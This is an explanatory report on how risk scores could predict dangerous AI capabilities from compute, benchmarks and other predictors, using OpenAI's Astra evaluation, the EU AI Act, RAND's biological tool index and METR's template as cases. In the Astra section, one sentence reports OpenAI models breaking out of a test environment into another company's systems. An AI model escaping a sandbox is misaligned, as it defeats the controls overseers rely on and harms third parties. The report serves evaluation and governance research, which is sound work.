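# Scoring AI models for dangerous capabilities from a few predictors when such capabilities are rare

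## What is being scored and why

Some AI models may be able to help a person cause severe harm, for example by designing a pathogen or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Developers and governments want to know which models have these dangerous capabilities, and they usually find out by having specialists test a model at length. A risk score takes less work. It uses a fixed rule to combine a few easily observed facts about a model, such as how much computation went into its training and how it performs on public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), into one number that estimates whether the model has a dangerous capability. Courts and parole authorities use similarly built scores to estimate who will reoffend, and they have had many thousands of cases to learn from. The builders of AI scores have very few, because few models have a dangerous capability and confirmation comes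 late or never.

### Dangerous capabilities and capability thresholds

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could contribute to severe harm, such as expert-level help with biological weapons or autonomous cyberattacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the think tank CSIS, reserves the term for a skill that materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. Those constraints depend on the user. A model that explains uranium enrichment hardly helps a hobbyist build a bomb, because the hobbyist has no centrifuges, but it might significantly help a state with a nuclear industry, which already has them. Evaluators therefore have to specify the user and the harm before testing.

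Developers write capability thresholds, which are the levels of a dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical set, covering biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. OpenAI counts harm as severe only on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost. It defines two levels in each area, High and, above it, Critical.

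For cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

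In May 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to track the threat it had in mind more closely. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" people who threaten such harm, and the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The same model could meet the old threshold but not the new one, so anyone who scores models against a threshold has to say which version they mean.

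### How a full evaluation works

In a full evaluation, specialists test a model hands-on to determine whether it has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's framework divides this testing into two layers. The cheap layer consists of automated tests, called scalable evaluations, that measure something close to the capability in question. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a result that OpenAI has decided beforehand will count as a warning. The expensive layer, the "deep dives", can include experts trying to draw dangerous help out of the model, laboratory studies with human participants, and tests by outside organisations.

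In both layers, testers try to get the model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation. They use its strongest settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the best available software for giving it tools. Staff then write up the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deep dives. OpenAI describes the determination as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so it isn't made by applying a formula to the test results.

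The biology results for Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, are an example of what the group has to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, lists four automated tests for the High level, all on laboratory troubleshooting. Astra scored 55.8% on 322 virology questions, above the indicative threshold of 31%, which is roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile achieves. It was also above the threshold on questions about unpublished laboratory procedures, with 48.4% against 36.4%, but below it on questions about published procedures, with 41.4% against 54%.

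The remaining test covered know-how that only practitioners have. Astra scored 63.3% against a threshold of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because it reasons that they hide ability, and this raises the score to 90%. It therefore reported that Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, instead of the two given by raw scores, and decided to treat Astra as High in biology as a precaution. It added that laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

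OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so it needs to err on the safe side. Counting refusals as successes is one way to do this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the whole purpose of testing is to establish an upper bound. The objection is fair, because when a model fails a test, the testers know only that they could not elicit the ability with the methods and time they had, and somebody with better methods may still succeed.

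### The Astra decision of August 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal test results and expert assessments. Axios first reported the news in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical and was still testing it.

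A finding of "cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is safe. OpenAI attached no probability to it, and the phrase could fit a chance of 10% or 80%. Even so, the company responded by pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and by monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold. Astra was only part of the reason. In July, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Much of the delay and expense would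 have been unnecessary if Astra had turned out to be harmless, but waiting for certainty would have left a model able to attack hardened systems running for weeks under weaker controls.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra Critical, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one, and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 flaws that had become public too recently to be in its training data. Astra still far outperformed Sol, and it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

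Specialists at the company then set Astra to attack a widely used browser, supervising for safety but giving no hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and after 12 more hours it had one on the official release. Astra also compromised an operating system kernel within 12 hours.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security laboratory Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, against 34 for Sol, and none in the hardest class. OpenAI's system card also records that Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and no benchmark determines whether the results on a browser and a kernel, together with Irregular's, meet it. OpenAI had much better evidence than in August, but it still had to use judgment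 in deciding that they did.

Developers had acted on this sort of uncertainty before. In May 2025, Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that Anthropic was launching Claude Opus 4 under tighter protections because, according to its chief scientist, such models might be able to help would-be terrorists make biological weapons.

### Why anyone would want a score as well

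OpenAI took 25 days to go from its first announcement to its verdict on Astra, even with ample money and strong reasons to hurry. Testing for biological capabilities is slower, since the strongest evidence comes from people doing laboratory work with and without a model's help. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from early 2025, already described expert testing as slower and more expensive than benchmarks. It also explained that developers could not simply rely on benchmarks instead, because models were outgrowing them faster and faster.

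Many models never get a full evaluation. OpenAI's framework applies only to models that OpenAI deploys. Even among those, a smaller or modified version of a model below the High threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a jump in ability. Models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are free to download are a harder problem because anyone can retrain them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, estimate that such models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

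Frameworks that chatbot companies write for their own products also do not cover specialised biological tools. CSIS describes researchers who used language models of DNA to design viruses that infect bacteria, made nearly 300 of them, and found 16 that worked. Schemes already exist that score such tools as well as general AI models.

Some decisions also come before there is a finished model to test. OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards on any model that the company forecasts will reach Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and by November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described checks at each stage from research to release. Before a model is finished, the company can use the planned training computation and the results of earlier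 models, but not the finished model's own test results.

A developer or regulator could use a score to decide which models to send to the specialists first, and how carefully to handle a model until they are done. The score would be crude. A fixed rule would have counted Astra's 100% on ExploitBench in full, whereas a person reading the transcripts noticed that the model was remembering old flaws. But two people who enter the same facts into the rule get the same number, and anyone can later compare that number with what happened, which is much harder to do with a holistic judgment.

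### Three things a score might predict

A score's outcome is whatever it is meant to predict. "What happened" can mean several things, and scores differ in which one they predict.

The result of a full evaluation is the most direct outcome, because testers work with the model itself. It is still subject to the uncertainty described above, and some results are hard to record. For example, OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology without having established that it is High, and a table that allows only "yes" or "no" can't record this properly.

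A score can instead predict an expert panel's classification, in which specialists read what is known about a model or tool and assign it a level without running the tests. A panel can classify tools that nobody will ever test, but a score fitted to its labels reproduces the panel's opinions, including its mistakes. Full evaluations also rely on expert opinion, though less. For example, OpenAI set the indicative thresholds for three of its tests of Critical biological capability after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

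People ultimately care about harm in the world, which test results may not predict. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, however, mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work.

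Real misuse is even further removed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from cyber operations to biological misuse. The people behind it used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Its most capable classes, Fable and Mythos, appeared only in one case of illicit distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they are a poor sample. Even so, a score that ranked Claude models by capability would have poorly predicted which ones appear in them, since misuse also depends on access, safeguards and popularity.

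From here on, "outcome" means the result of a full evaluation, unless a study or scheme is described as using a panel's classification or real-world harm instead.

### The basic vocabulary, on twenty invented models

The remaining terms are easiest to explain on an example. Suppose that specialists have fully evaluated twenty AI models against a cyber threshold. All the figures are invented. A predictor is a cheaply observed feature of a model that goes into the score, and this example has three of them:

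- whether training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations
- whether the model solves over half of a public hacking benchmark
- whether it can work with software tools for a full day unaided

The score is a single number or category that a fixed rule computes from the predictors. Here the rule gives one point for each "yes", so scores run from 0 to 3. The maker of the score has also stated how likely a model with each score is to have crossed the threshold.

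| Score | Models | Crossed the threshold | Observed share | Probability stated by the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% | 15% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 90% |

*Invented data.*

A positive case is a model for which the outcome being predicted is true, which here means the model crossed the threshold. The base rate is the share of positive cases in the population being scored. Here 4 of the 20 models are positive, so the base rate is 20%.

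Suppose the maker flags every model with two points or more. Sensitivity, the share of positive cases that are flagged, is then three of four, or 75%. Specificity, the share of negative cases that are left unflagged, is 13 of 16, or 81%. Half of the six flagged models are positive, and that proportion would fall if positive cases were rarer.

These figures depend on where the threshold lies, even when the models and the score stay the same. Suppose the developer rewrites the threshold more strictly, as Anthropic did with its threshold for novel weapons, so that only the two models with three points still count as having crossed it. The base rate then drops to 10%, sensitivity rises to 100%, and specificity falls to 14 in 18, or 78%.

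Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The score in the table looks well calibrated for models that scored one point, where the maker stated 15% and the observed share was 17%. The match looks poor for models that scored two points, with 50% stated and 25% observed, but there were only four of them. If each had an even chance of being positive, one or none would be positive 31% of the time, so that row gives little reason to think the maker's figure is wrong.

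## Scores now applied to AI models and biological tools

Most existing schemes for scoring AI models and tools assign a category, such as "high concern", without a probability. A category is easy to act on, but nobody can check its accuracy afterwards unless its makers said in advance how often it should be right. The schemes also combine their predictors in different ways, and the choice of method can change a model's rating even when everyone agrees on the facts.

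### The EU AI Act

The best-known rule is Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which is legally binding. It covers general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to threaten public health, safety or society as a whole. The law presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This score uses a single, rough predictor, but a developer can calculate it before training begins.

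A developer whose model exceeds the threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue that the model is an exception. If the model stays in the class, the developer must assess and reduce the risks, for instance by restricting who can use it.

The Commission can also put a model below the line into the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In doing so it must have regard to seven criteria, which legislators set out in Annex XIII of the Act in 2024:

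- the number of parameters (learned numbers) in the model
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as a named example
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
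- the number of registered end users

The Act gives these criteria no weights and sets no total for a model to reach, so two officials could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether to designate it. Annex XIII is a checklist for a holistic judgment, much like the one OpenAI's advisory group makes, and not a score. Its last two criteria also concern how much harm a model could spread, so they would be little help in predicting the result of a full evaluation.

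In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined ESM3, an AI model of proteins that fits these rules badly. The user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Qureshi and colleagues judged that it could plausibly ease four of the seven steps between intending a biological attack and carrying one out. Their rating is subjective and based on ESM3's documentation, and they cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add to the real-world risk.

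Despite its title, the paper concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. Only a general-purpose model can be in the systemic-risk class, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language. ESM3 generates proteins, so it is excluded before the 10^25 threshold or Annex XIII is considered.

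Qureshi and colleagues argue that the Commission could still designate ESM3 if it read "general-purpose" more broadly. The guidelines are not binding, and a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act treats a billion parameters, together with large-scale training, as a sign of generality. ESM3's smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters. Another recital suggests a narrower reading, since its examples of general-purpose models all involve text, images, audio or video. Annex XIII's mention of biological sequences is better evidence that legislators had biological models in mind, but it only helps once a model counts as general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues recommend that the Commission designate ESM3 and revise the guidelines.

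The compute figure in their argument looks wrong. They give 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest version of ESM3, trained on 771 billion tokens (the small units into which a model's data is split). A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives about 6.5 × 10^21 for a model of that size. The developer would have had to run the model through its data 165 times to reach the higher figure. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would need between two and three passes, so the figure probably belongs to that one. If so, the small version, which anyone can download, is below both the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models and the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk.

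The Act gives no probability that a model above 10^25 operations is dangerous, so there is no prediction to check for calibration. Qureshi and colleagues also do not compare the threshold with the results of full evaluations.

### The Global Risk Index

Compute is a poor guide to dangerous capabilities in specialised biological tools, many of which need little of it. For these tools, RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. According to Zakaria's (2026) RAND Europe slides, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the team defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering and immune system modelling, and found 1,131 tools across them. It selected 57 at the frontier, assessed each one, and calculated a composite score.

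The assessments cover a tool's misuse-relevant capability, maturity and availability, according to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026). Zakaria's slides do not give the formula that turns these into the composite score.

The index assigns each tool one of three levels of action. RAND's project page, *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, lists 13 of the 57 tools as Red, meaning high concern, and 15 as Amber, meaning they warrant a case-by-case follow-up assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that 61.5% of the Red tools, or 8 of the 13, are fully open source. Nobody can recall or restrict a tool once its code and weights are public, so a Red rating comes too late to limit access to these eight.

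A Red rating has no legal consequences, but it helps to decide which tools specialists should examine first. Zakaria recommends that specialists urgently test the priority tools in more depth and that funders invest in safeguards. In the index, 13 of the 57 tools (23%) are rated Red, but this is not a base rate, because the team picked the 57 for being at the frontier. The 13 make up about 1% of all the tools the team found. Neither percentage is the share of tools with a confirmed dangerous capability, because assessors assign the ratings before the deeper testing.

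That later testing would be a natural check on the index, but neither Zakaria nor RAND reports comparing the ratings with any outcome. Manlangit and colleagues point out that the index does not name the 57 tools, which they interpret as a precaution against directing people to the most dangerous ones. The precaution seems sensible to them, and they also take it in their own work. But it means only people who have the list can find out whether Red tools do worse in testing than the rest.

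The ratings also go out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old when the team did its research. To address this, RAND is developing the Risk Index Observatory, a platform it intends to update continuously. A language model specialised in the field will first screen new tools using their technical descriptions, and experts will review the ones that matter most. RAND will publish summaries and share the detailed assessments with trusted government users.

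RAND also plans a calculator for developers of biological tools. A developer will enter the tool's characteristics and planned release method, and the calculator will return a risk assessment and point to voluntary safeguards. RAND promises a "calibrated" self-assessment, but calibration requires data on outcomes, and RAND's page does not mention any. Until such data exist, the calculator could at most be calibrated to the opinions of RAND's assessors. Developers also have an incentive to skew their answers, though RAND weakens it by saying that the result will not serve as a safety certificate.

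In February 2026 a RAND team published another scoring method, *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*. It scores the use of AI to modify selected capabilities of viruses, whereas the index scores tools. The distinction matters because one tool can have many uses. The risk tiers in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also depend on context, because a single capability can support routine research on treatments or contribute to serious misuse.

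### METR's template and the tiered access proposal

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has drafted a template for developers whose models are still well behind the best. Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a developer may treat a model as safe from catastrophic risk if it meets three conditions:

- It scores below a set line on every one of several general benchmarks, covering knowledge, mathematics and programming.
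- It scores below a set line on every one of several cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
- Its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If a model fails any of these, the developer moves to a fuller set of measures. Among other things, it evaluates the model intensively for dangerous capabilities, making serious efforts to elicit them, and strengthens security and safeguards to address whatever the evaluations find. The developer must stop work on more capable models if it cannot confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate.

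METR left the thresholds in its template blank. To help developers choose them, it supplies reference scores, such as 79% for human experts and 57.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, and advises setting thresholds significantly below the scores of both the experts and the reference models. It also calls benchmarks "only an approximate proxy" for risky capabilities. Without thresholds, the template makes no testable predictions, and METR reports no trial of a completed version. The reference models date from 2024, and most general-purpose models released in 2026 would probably exceed thresholds set below those models' scores. A developer would have to raise the thresholds for the rule to separate one new model from another.

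Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a scheme that decides who may use an AI system. They rate a system from 1 to 3 on four axes: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure or misuse in its field, and a combination of intended use and demonstrated safety. The system's tier is the highest of the four ratings:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_usage/safety)

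Tier 1 systems are meant for learning, and both the systems and their weights can be open to everyone. Tier 2 users may have to register and accept monitoring. Tier 3 systems are available only to vetted organisations, which use them under their own names through a service that logs their activity and can cut off their access. A high rating on capability or autonomy overrides the stated purpose, so a developer cannot get a powerful system into Tier 1 by calling it educational.

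Safety ratings can change quickly. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, tested four leading models again a few weeks after its first run. The share of dangerous questions refused rose by 28 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and fell by 15 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 12 for xAI's Grok 4.20. Developers had changed the safeguards but kept the model names, so an assessor who rated the safety of GPT-5.5 in May would have had to rate it again in July.

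On the capability axis, Toh and Jain let training compute raise a system's tier but not lower it, and they want specialists' evaluations of dangerous capabilities to decide whether a system belongs in Tier 2 or Tier 3. This is a reasonable way to control access, but the scheme cannot replace full evaluations because it needs their results at the boundary that matters most. The scheme remains a proposal, and Toh and Jain describe its curves as "illustrative, not measured" and report no test against outcomes.

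METR's template works in almost the same way as Toh and Jain's formula, with two levels instead of three. If every result has to stay below its threshold, a single result above one flags the model. Rules like this miss few dangerous models, provided that at least one test detects the danger, but false alarms become more common as tests are added. Suppose, with invented figures, that a harmless model has a 5% chance of exceeding each of eight thresholds by luck. If the results were independent, the rule would flag 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%, of harmless models. Scores on similar benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so the true figure would be lower, but adding a benchmark can never reduce it.

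### One tool under three rules

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* bases its tiers on the interaction of misuse-relevant capability, accessibility and the consequences of the biological function affected. Suppose assessors rate a hypothetical tool from 1 to 5 on each factor. They give it 5 for capability and 4 for consequences, but 1 for accessibility because its developer shares it with only a few vetted laboratories.

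The cutoffs between verdicts need to be comparable across the rules, so here, under each rule, Amber starts at the score of a tool rated 3 on everything and Red at the score of a tool rated 4 on everything.

| Rule | Score of the tool | Amber starts at | Red starts at | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the ratings | 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 | 9 | 12 | Amber |
| Multiply the ratings | 5 × 4 × 1 = 20 | 27 | 64 | No action |
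| Take the highest rating | 5 | 3 | 4 | Red |

*Invented data.*

With the lines drawn this way, the three rules always have the same order of strictness. Adding the ratings is equivalent to comparing their average with the lines. Multiplying them is equivalent to comparing their geometric mean, the cube root of the product, which is never above the average. The highest rating is never below the average. For this tool, the three figures are 3.3, 2.7 and 5. They would be identical if its ratings were equal, and they move further apart as the ratings become more uneven.

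Multiplying makes sense if every factor is necessary for harm, like the steps of an attack. Suppose an attacker must complete seven steps and has a 50% chance at each (these numbers are also invented). The chance of completing all seven is 0.5^7, or 0.8%. If a tool raises the chance to 75% at four of the steps, the overall chance rises to 4%, about five times as high. The same reasoning explains why the tool in the table scores low, since few people can use it. If the tool leaked and its accessibility rose to 5, the product would jump from 20 to 100 and the verdict would go straight from no action to Red.

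Taking the highest rating makes sense if any one factor is enough to cause concern, but it fails badly with accessibility. A harmless classroom model that anyone can download might get 1 for capability, 1 for consequences and 5 for accessibility, so its overall rating would be Red. Toh and Jain avoid this problem because they use the tier to decide accessibility instead of including it as an axis.

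Adding ratings lets a high rating on one factor make up for a low rating on another. This works well when the factors are imperfect measures of the same thing, such as two benchmarks of hacking skill, because a poor result on one might be bad luck. It works less well when the factors measure different things, such as capability and accessibility, because being easy to access doesn't make up for a lack of capability.

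The right rule therefore depends on what the score is meant to predict. If it is harm in the world, accessibility belongs in the score, and there is a good case for multiplying. If it is the result of a full evaluation, accessibility should be left out, because restricting access to a tool does not change what specialists would find when they tested it. The tool in the table would then have only its scores of 5 and 4, and all three rules would rate it Red.

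Multiplying ratings can also make the ranking of tools depend on how the levels are numbered. Ratings from 1 to 5 show only order, and the distances between them are arbitrary. A tool rated 5, 5 and 1 scores 25, while a tool rated 3, 3 and 2 scores 18. If the assessors number the same five levels from 0 to 4, the first tool scores 0 and the second scores 4. Adding does not have this problem, since renumbering lowers every total by the same amount. But adding still treats a step from 1 to 2 as equal to a step from 4 to 5, and each factor as equally important, and somebody has to decide whether that is right.

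### Expert-built Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network replaces ratings with probabilities. Its builders draw a diagram of the factors, with an arrow from each factor to those it influences, and state how likely each factor is given the ones that point to it. When data are scarce, experts estimate these probabilities by judgment. The network then calculates the probability of the outcome from whatever is known about an AI model.

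The arrows let the network avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose, using invented figures, that experts think 10% of a group of models have a dangerous cyber capability. They give a model with the capability an 80% chance of passing a hacking benchmark, and a model without it a 20% chance. A second benchmark has the same pass rates.

Before testing, the odds that a model has the capability are 1 to 9. Passing the first benchmark multiplies those odds by 80/20, or 4, which raises the probability to 31%. If the two benchmarks were unrelated, passing the second would multiply the odds by 4 again and raise the probability to 64%.

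But suppose the benchmarks contain similar tasks, so models that pass one usually pass the other. The experts draw an arrow between them and state that, among models that pass the first benchmark, 95% of those with the capability and 80% of those without it also pass the second. The second pass then multiplies the odds by only 95/80, or about 1.2, and the probability is 35%. A rule that adds a point for each benchmark would give this model two points in both situations.

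The network outputs a probability, which is easier to check than a colour, but it requires many expert judgments. A yes-or-no factor that depends on three other yes-or-no factors needs eight probabilities, one for each combination, and one that depends on five needs 32. Some combinations will describe models that do not exist yet, so the experts will have no cases on which to base those probabilities.

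## How well compute and benchmarks predict dangerous capabilities

People who build a score, whether by adding up points or filling in a Bayesian network, must choose which facts about a model to include. The four common predictors are training compute, an index of general capability, benchmarks in the dangerous field itself, and release date. Researchers have tested all four, but mostly on how well they predict benchmark scores. A predictor that does well on that test can still be of little use for predicting the result of a full evaluation.

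### Training compute

The argument for using training compute as a predictor is based on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers have fitted to many training runs. These formulas estimate a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next piece of text) from its size and the amount of training data. Larger runs lower the loss, and models with a lower loss tend to do better on tests.

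A back-test applies a forecasting method to past data and compares the forecasts with what came next. The main one for compute is *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by the research institute Epoch AI. It used 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, covering a 100,000-fold range of compute. For each model, Epoch AI calculated how much compute an ideally proportioned model would need to reach the same loss. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that figure to scores on two broad collections of questions, BIG-Bench and MMLU, using only the weaker models, and compared the curve's predictions with the stronger models' scores.

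The average error was 6 percentage points when forecasting one order of magnitude of compute ahead, and it grew with distance. Forecasts based only on poorly performing models were bad, because scores can rise steeply later. Single tasks were also harder to predict than averages over many tasks. The method predicted more than half of them with less than 10% error but missed some by much more. This is a problem for risk scores, because a dangerous capability is more like a single task than an average over hundreds.

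Compute has become a weaker predictor of capability since 2023, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an earlier estimate that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Its own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is 16-fold to 60-fold a year, counting improvements made after the main training run.

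If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold a year, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using 10^25 after about two years. At 16-fold a year they would need ten months, and at 60-fold less than seven. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds that the requirement falls several-fold each year, but notes that relaxing some assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. Even the slowest of these rates would make a fixed compute threshold obsolete within a few years.

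In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter points out that because Kaplan said "most", the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

According to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that compute tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders had expected, and that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, the same as in the EU's AI Act. A score that gave a point for passing 10^26 would have given none to most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the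 frontier. Lowering the threshold would catch them, along with a larger number of harmless models.

Compute is still informative when one developer trains several models at about the same time with the same methods, because the largest run usually produces the strongest model. It is less informative for a regulator, who has to compare models from different developers and years.

In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead argues that compute predicts the capabilities of chatbots well, but that biological tools are too varied for it to work reliably. A tool that predicts whether a virus could evade a vaccine could be far more dangerous than one that predicts the structure of a protein, even if it was trained with a fraction of the compute. Halstead found only three publicly known models above 10^23 operations, the threshold that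 a US executive order had set for models trained mainly on biological data.

Halstead leaves open how good a proxy compute is for these tools. The question is hard to settle because testing whether a tool can design a more dangerous virus could mean making the virus.

### Capability indexes and how they merge benchmarks

A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number for general ability. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI reports for 264 models. It uses 59 benchmarks, including chess puzzles, advanced mathematics, software engineering and two hacking tests, Cybench and ExploitBench.

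Epoch AI first puts the results on a common scale from 0 to 1. On multiple-choice tests, the score expected from guessing becomes 0. Where a benchmark has a known share of faulty questions, the best achievable score becomes 1. For example, 43% of the easier problems in the first version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, had errors, so a score of 57% becomes 1. If a model has several results on a benchmark under different settings, Epoch AI keeps the highest. It drops models with fewer than four results.

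No model has taken every test, so a plain average would reward models that had taken the easy ones. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of unofficial notes on Anthropic's use of the index, explains that the index avoids this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. In its usual form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

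score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values of all three that best reproduce the known results. Suppose, with invented figures, that two benchmarks have difficulties of 0 and 2, and that a is 1 for both. A model that scores 73% on the easy one and a model that scores 27% on the hard one both have an ability of 1, although they never took the same test.

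The combined score depends on which benchmarks go into it. Anthropic calculates its own version from hundreds of mostly internal tests, and the *Epoch AI* page of the same notes warns that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of how the two versions differ. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's includes more coding and agent tasks, while high scores on Epoch AI's depend mostly on mathematics. If so, the two would rank a model with unusual strengths differently.

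One number can summarise many benchmarks only because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that a single common component accounts for around 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. When benchmarks overlap this much, each additional one adds little new information about a specific dangerous capability.

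Suppose, as an invented example, that general benchmarks correlate 0.89 with general ability, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Suppose also that hacking ability correlates 0.7 with general ability and has no other connection to these benchmarks. The benchmarks would then correlate about 0.62 with hacking ability and explain only about 39% of the variation in it.

| General benchmarks averaged | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with hacking ability |
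|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.70 |

*Invented data.*

Averaging cancels out differences specific to individual benchmarks, so the average of ten measures general ability almost perfectly. But its correlation with hacking ability can't exceed 0.7, which leaves about half of the variation in hacking ability unexplained. A single hacking benchmark with a correlation of 0.8 would predict hacking ability better than any number of general ones. Including hacking tests in a general index helps little, because two tests out of 59 barely change the total. A model that was exceptional at hacking but average at everything else would still have a nearly average index.

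### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure that falls between compute and benchmarks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts data it has not seen. Developers usually report its logarithm, which is the loss after pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, before reinforcement learning). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that most other techniques use what this process produces.

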